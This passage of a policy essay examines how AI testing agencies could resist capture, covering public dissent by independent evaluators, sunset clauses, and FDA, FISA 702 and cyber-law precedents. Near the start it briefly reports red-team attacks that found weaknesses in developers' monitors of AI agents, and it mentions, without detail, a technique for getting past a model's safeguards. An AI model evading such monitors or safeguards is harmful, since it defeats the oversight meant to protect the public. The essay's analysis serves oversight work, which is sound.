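A sceptic could reply that an evaluator who has a security clearance and can't publish is just another insider. There is a lot of truth in this. The auditors who examined the NSA's Trailblazer programme were right about its problems, but the agency carried on with it for more than a year.

Even a silent evaluator can be useful if the developer wants to fix its mistakes. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI also found weaknesses. But a silent evaluator doesn't help when the developer or the agency would prefer not to know about the problems.

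The evaluator could do more if it had to say publicly, after every decision, whether it agreed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of an agency's decisions are sound. An independent evaluator agrees with 90% of the sound decisions and 20% of the unsound ones. A timid evaluator agrees with 99% of the sound decisions and 80% of the unsound ones. A reader who sees only the verdict can then work out how likely it is that the decision was sound:

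| Evaluator | If it agrees | If it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 33% |
| Timid | 83% | 17% |

When a timid evaluator agrees with a decision, readers learn almost nothing, because the chance that the decision was sound was already 80%. Its disagreement is more alarming than an independent evaluator's, because it objects only when it is fairly sure. But it would object to only one in five unsound decisions, while an independent evaluator would object to four in five. Publishing an evaluator's verdict therefore can't replace independence, and a timid evaluator's approval could give people false confidence.

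An evaluator who disagrees should also say whether the agency was too lenient or too strict, because "we disagree" could mean either. In the June dispute, a cleared evaluator could have said whether the evidence supported pausing Fable 5, without describing the technique for getting past its safeguards, and the public would have learned more than it did from the government.

The evaluator should also be able to say that it couldn't tell. A useful statement would include how many days the evaluator had, what level of access it got, whether anyone refused its requests, and whether its conclusion depended on something it had to leave out. METR already publishes some of this information in the redaction summaries at the top of its reports.

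Some disagreements would be risky to publish. If an evaluator announced that an agency had wrongly cleared a model, attackers would know which model to try. The agency could have a short, fixed period to respond before the evaluator published its statement. The evaluator would have to issue a statement after every decision, so that silence couldn't be mistaken for agreement. Neither the agency nor the developer should be able to change the statement.

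If an evaluator disagreed publicly, people with more power would also know where to look. METR's November report revealed the existence of important evidence that readers couldn't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggested that Congress demand the full version and subpoena Anthropic. A committee that would never have thought to request a secret file has a good reason to do so once an evaluator has said that the file doesn't support the decision.

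## Do sunset rules limit capture or invite more lobbying?

Sunset rules can both limit capture and invite more lobbying. A sunset rule ends a power, a programme or a secret on a set date unless someone renews it. A congressional committee could ignore an evaluator's public disagreement for years, but this is harder when the agency's power is about to expire. Companies also know the date and can plan their lobbying around it. Recent American renewals suggest that sunset rules limit capture mainly when the people voting on renewal can see how the programme has performed.

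### Ending a power and ending a secret

Suppose Congress gave an agency the power to review frontier models for three years. By the end, members could find out how long the reviews took, which models the agency cleared and whether any of those models caused harm, none of which anyone could have known at the start. If developers had captured the agency, they would need Congress to vote to renew its power, and members could compare the agency's promises with its results before voting.

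A sunset rule on secrecy does not change the agency's powers. It might require the agency to publish, a year after clearing a model, its reasons for doing so. The official writing those reasons would expect rival developers and journalists to read them eventually, which makes it riskier to do the developer a favour.

A law with an expiry date ends if nobody acts, but a secret document stays secret until someone reviews and publishes it. An agency can therefore keep a document secret past the date its secrecy should end just by being slow to review or publish it.

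### Do repeated votes help lobbyists?

Laws that expire make up a significant part of Congress's work, according to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007). The main argument for them is that legislators facing a new problem can act on what they know and correct the law as they learn more. Correcting a permanent law is harder because its supporters only have to block a repeal, while supporters of a temporary law have to find a majority again to renew it.

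Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that expiry dates tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they give lobbyists repeated chances to influence lawmakers. Under McChesney's theory of rent extraction, each expiry also threatens somebody's profits, and legislators can ask for something in return for removing the threat.

It's not obvious that sunset rules would make companies spend more on lobbying in total. Suppose a rule is worth $10 million a year to a company with a 5% annual discount rate. A permanent rule is worth $200 million to the company, and a five-year rule about $43 million. But the five-year rule and all its future renewals together are also worth $200 million, so the company has the same amount to gain either way.

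Sunset rules raise the total cost of campaigning. If each campaign costs $2 million, a permanent law requires only one, while renewals every five years cost about $9 million in today's money. A large developer could easily afford that, but a consumer group might not. However, renewal also gives a consumer group that lost the first vote another chance, which a permanent law wouldn't.

Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, find Kysar's argument convincing for tax but think she applies it too broadly. This seems fair, because legislators can usually predict who will benefit from a tax break, so they learn little by waiting, but they know much less about how well a new system for testing AI models will work.

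The effect of an expiry date also depends on what happens without a renewal. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if the temporary one expired, not on the temporary policy. If AI reviews would stop at expiry, developers who dislike them need only prevent a vote, while developers who see the reviews as a barrier to smaller rivals would have to lobby for renewal.

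### What happened in the states

When Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, reformers hoped that regular reviews would get rid of agencies that couldn't show their value. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research since then as mixed. Enthusiasm had faded by the 1990s, and several states repealed or replaced their laws. *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation* is harsher about the sunset movement of that era, saying legislators rubber-stamped most extensions.

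The results may be mixed partly because researchers compared different things. Cicero Institute's *New Research* points out that earlier studies lumped together sunsets for whole agencies, sunsets for individual rules, and reviews led by the executive.

A high renewal rate also doesn't prove that the reviews were useless. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) treats sunset review as a bargaining tool that lets a legislature limit the governor's influence over state boards. An agency might change its behaviour to avoid a fight over renewal, so the legislature would rarely have to close it. But this reduces capture only if the industry has less influence over the legislature than over the agency.

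Texas has one of the better records. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) reports that the Texas sunset commission recently proposed 100 changes to state law and issued 106 instructions to managers, with estimated net savings of $135 million over five years. The centre estimates that the process saved $17 for every dollar spent on it. These figures suggest that a properly funded review can improve an agency. They are weak evidence about capture, because an agency can be cheap to run and still serve the industry.

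### Drug fees and 127 meetings with industry

The FDA's power to charge drug companies for reviews expires every five years. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the current version runs out in September 2027, and the FDA would need a new law to keep collecting the fees. The next version would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032.

Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do in return for the fees. Orelli (2026) reports in *BIO 2026* that they held 127 sessions this time. The FDA also met patient and consumer groups. The seventh of those meetings, on May 20, 2026, lasted half an hour, and its purpose, according to FDA minutes (2026), was to confirm that the talks with industry had ended.

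The public could comment on the draft until October 16, and the FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The FDA and the companies had spent more than a year agreeing on the draft before outsiders saw it in full.

The drug industry seems to have won at least one concession. The administration had wanted to charge companies $10 million for running a drug's first human trial overseas. In April, BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that the draft deal would instead take $2 million off the fees of companies that ran such trials in the US. The deal wasn't final then, and the concession concerns where companies test drugs rather than how safe the drugs must be.

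Some of the draft might help patients. It would let the FDA extend a review deadline once, which could reduce rushed approvals. The FDA also publishes the dates and topics of its sessions with industry, so outsiders know far more about these talks than about the White House's meetings with AI developers.

The bigger problem is that the FDA needs the deal, because fees cover most of the cost of its drug reviews. If the fees lapsed, the agency would lose that money, but companies would face slower reviews, which limits how hard they can bargain. An AI testing agency that relied on fees might be in a weaker position, because if reviews stopped, developers could still release their models.

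### Section 702 and a secret court ruling

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies, without a court order for each target. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to the targets, and the FBI can search for those messages without a warrant.

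The expiry dates have had some good effects. When Congress extended Section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's internal approval rules for searches for Americans' data. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the FBI's count of these searches as 119,383 in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Staff at the government's privacy oversight board also published a report in time for the April 2026 deadline.

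But the counts may be incomplete. In February 2025 the Justice Department told the surveillance court that an FBI tool had been running searches that nobody counted. In a secret ruling on March 17, 2026, the court approved another year of collection but objected to other search tools, which let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the approvals or records that the law requires. VPNLab's *Senators* (2026) describes both problems, citing WIRED for the second.

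Congress therefore had to decide whether to renew the power when it could not publicly debate the most important recent evidence. It extended Section 702 for about six weeks in April. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release the ruling by May 15, but it did not. In June the Democratic senator Ron Wyden (2026), a critic of the power, urged colleagues to read his classified summary in a secure room before they voted.

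Section 702 expired on June 12, and Congress had not restored it as of early December, but the surveillance continued. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court approvals in force until they run out. The current approval lasts until March 17, 2027. The clause made the lapse less dangerous, but it also means that a law can expire while most of the activity it authorized continues.

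The government has to review rulings like this one for release within 180 days, which in this case meant by September 13. It had met a similar deadline the year before, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the court's March 2025 ruling on September 12 (ODNI, 2025). This time it missed the deadline, even though the attorney general had said in writing that he would meet it. On November 24, the privacy group EPIC sued to get the ruling.

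The delay may be innocent, since redacting a long ruling takes work and the government is appealing parts of it. But Jay Clayton, the official responsible for releasing it, who also leads the Super Intelligence Force, wants Congress to restore the power, so he has a reason not to hurry.

Supporters of a warrantless surveillance programme in both parties want to attach its renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, notes that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Whoever controls the timing of a renewal can therefore influence which Congress votes on it. The deadline also gives critics a chance to seek changes, and more than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages.

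### The law that helps keep the AI framework secret

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyberattack with the government or each other. The government cites the law as a reason to withhold the White House's AI framework.

The Act expired at the end of September 2025, during a fight over government funding. Congress has since revived it only for short periods. It has lapsed twice so far, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). In early September 2026, Congress used a stopgap funding bill to move the next expiry date from the end of that month to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

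Hardly anyone in Congress seems to oppose the Act itself. A House committee voted unanimously to extend it until 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. Paul wants to add an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The amendment has little to do with sharing data about cyberattacks, but the Act's deadline gives him leverage to push for it.

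The repeated deadlines have produced repeated lobbying, as Kysar would expect. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 industry groups pressed Congress for another extension in November, and that business groups want it to last ten years. But these companies are lobbying for fewer deadlines, which fits McChesney's theory better than the idea that companies welcome a new chance to lobby every few months.

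The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from joining in.

None of this worked as a check on how the government uses the Act to keep AI records secret. Congress approved the September extension while those records were still hidden, and legislators who wanted to keep the government open had to accept it as part of the bill. Letting the Act expire probably wouldn't open the records either, because its expiry clause keeps the protections for information companies shared while it was in force.

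### Why 25 years is too long

The US government already sets expiry dates for classified information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, made 25 years the default for automatically declassifying historically valuable records, with exemptions for some of the most sensitive. Under that default, the government's file on a model it tested in 2026 would be declassified at the end of 2051. By comparison, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had launched a newer version by June.

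The file would do little to deter a lenient official, though historians might still find it interesting. The official in the earlier example gains $0.5 million from leniency, gives up $0.1 million in promotion prospects and loses $2 million if caught. Suppose the $2 million loss halves with every five years of delay, because officials retire or move to jobs where an old scandal matters less.

| Delay before anyone can read the file | Cost of being caught | Chance of detection needed to deter the official |
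|---|---|---|
| None | $2m | 20% |
| 1 year | $1.74m | 23% |
| 5 years | $1m | 40% |
| 10 years | $0.5m | 80% |
| 25 years | $0.06m | Even certain detection isn't enough |

A one-year delay weakens deterrence very little in this example. The numbers are invented, and some officials care about their reputations for life, but a delay longer than officials typically stay in the job will probably weaken deterrence a lot.

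Declassification also doesn't guarantee publication. In August, an official described the AI framework as unclassified, but the public still can't read it. A useful rule would require the agency to publish the record on the sunset date and bar it from withholding the same information on other legal grounds.

### A fixed date or an event

The 2009 order also required officials to set an earlier date, or an event, for declassification if they could tell how long the information would stay sensitive. For an AI evaluation, the event could be the model's general release or the repair of the flaws found in the evaluation.

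Ending secrecy after a specific event can match the danger better than ending it on a fixed date. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses, and switching to safer encryption takes time. A rule forcing the companies to publish their methods after three months would have helped attackers. But if everyone had switched by then, a five-year rule would have kept the methods secret for no good reason.

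If a sunset depends on an event, someone can delay it by postponing the event. A developer might offer a model only to selected customers and never release it generally. Some hospital will always be running outdated software, so an agency could claim for years that a flaw isn't fully repaired. General release is easy for outsiders to verify, while repair usually isn't.

The best rule probably combines the two. The agency's reasons could become public at general release or a year after the decision, whichever comes first. Details of a software flaw could stay secret until a fix has been available for 90 days. If there is still no fix after a year, an official outside the testing agency could extend the secrecy of only the dangerous passages, for six months at a time, and would have to announce each extension. Some biology results may need many extensions, but the public would know how many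 had been granted.

### When renewal is a real check

Above all, the people who vote on renewal need evidence of how the programme performed, including its failures. For AI testing, they need to know which models the agency cleared that later caused harm, which reviews it didn't finish, and in which cases an independent evaluator disagreed. The agency's own totals aren't enough, as the uncounted FBI searches show. Someone other than the agency or the industry should check them, and the state should pay for the checking, as Texas does.

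Disclosure also has to come before the vote on renewal. Section 702 was originally due to expire in April, but the 180-day deadline for the surveillance ruling fell in September. Even if the government had met that deadline, the public would have read the ruling five months too late for the vote. A law on AI testing could end the secrecy of old results six months before the testing power expires, so that legislators could use them in a public debate on renewal.

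A short interval gives voters little evidence for judging the agency. Suppose an agency clears ten models a year and each has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident. The chance of at least one incident is 40% after one year, 79% after three and 92% after five. A first year without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the agency was careful. Three years may be a reasonable compromise, since the models and the tests will have changed a great deal by then.

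Congress should vote on renewing the power separately, because members can't easily reject a testing programme attached to the whole defence budget. Congress also needs to be able to let the power expire without ending all testing. Otherwise, legislators who worried about dangerous models would feel forced to renew a captured programme, and developers who wanted no testing could win by blocking the vote. The law could let basic testing continue after the deadline and end only the agency's power to keep the results secret and choose trusted partners.

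The White House framework currently meets none of these conditions. It rests on an executive order, which the president can keep or change without a vote in Congress, so creating a real renewal vote would take a new law.
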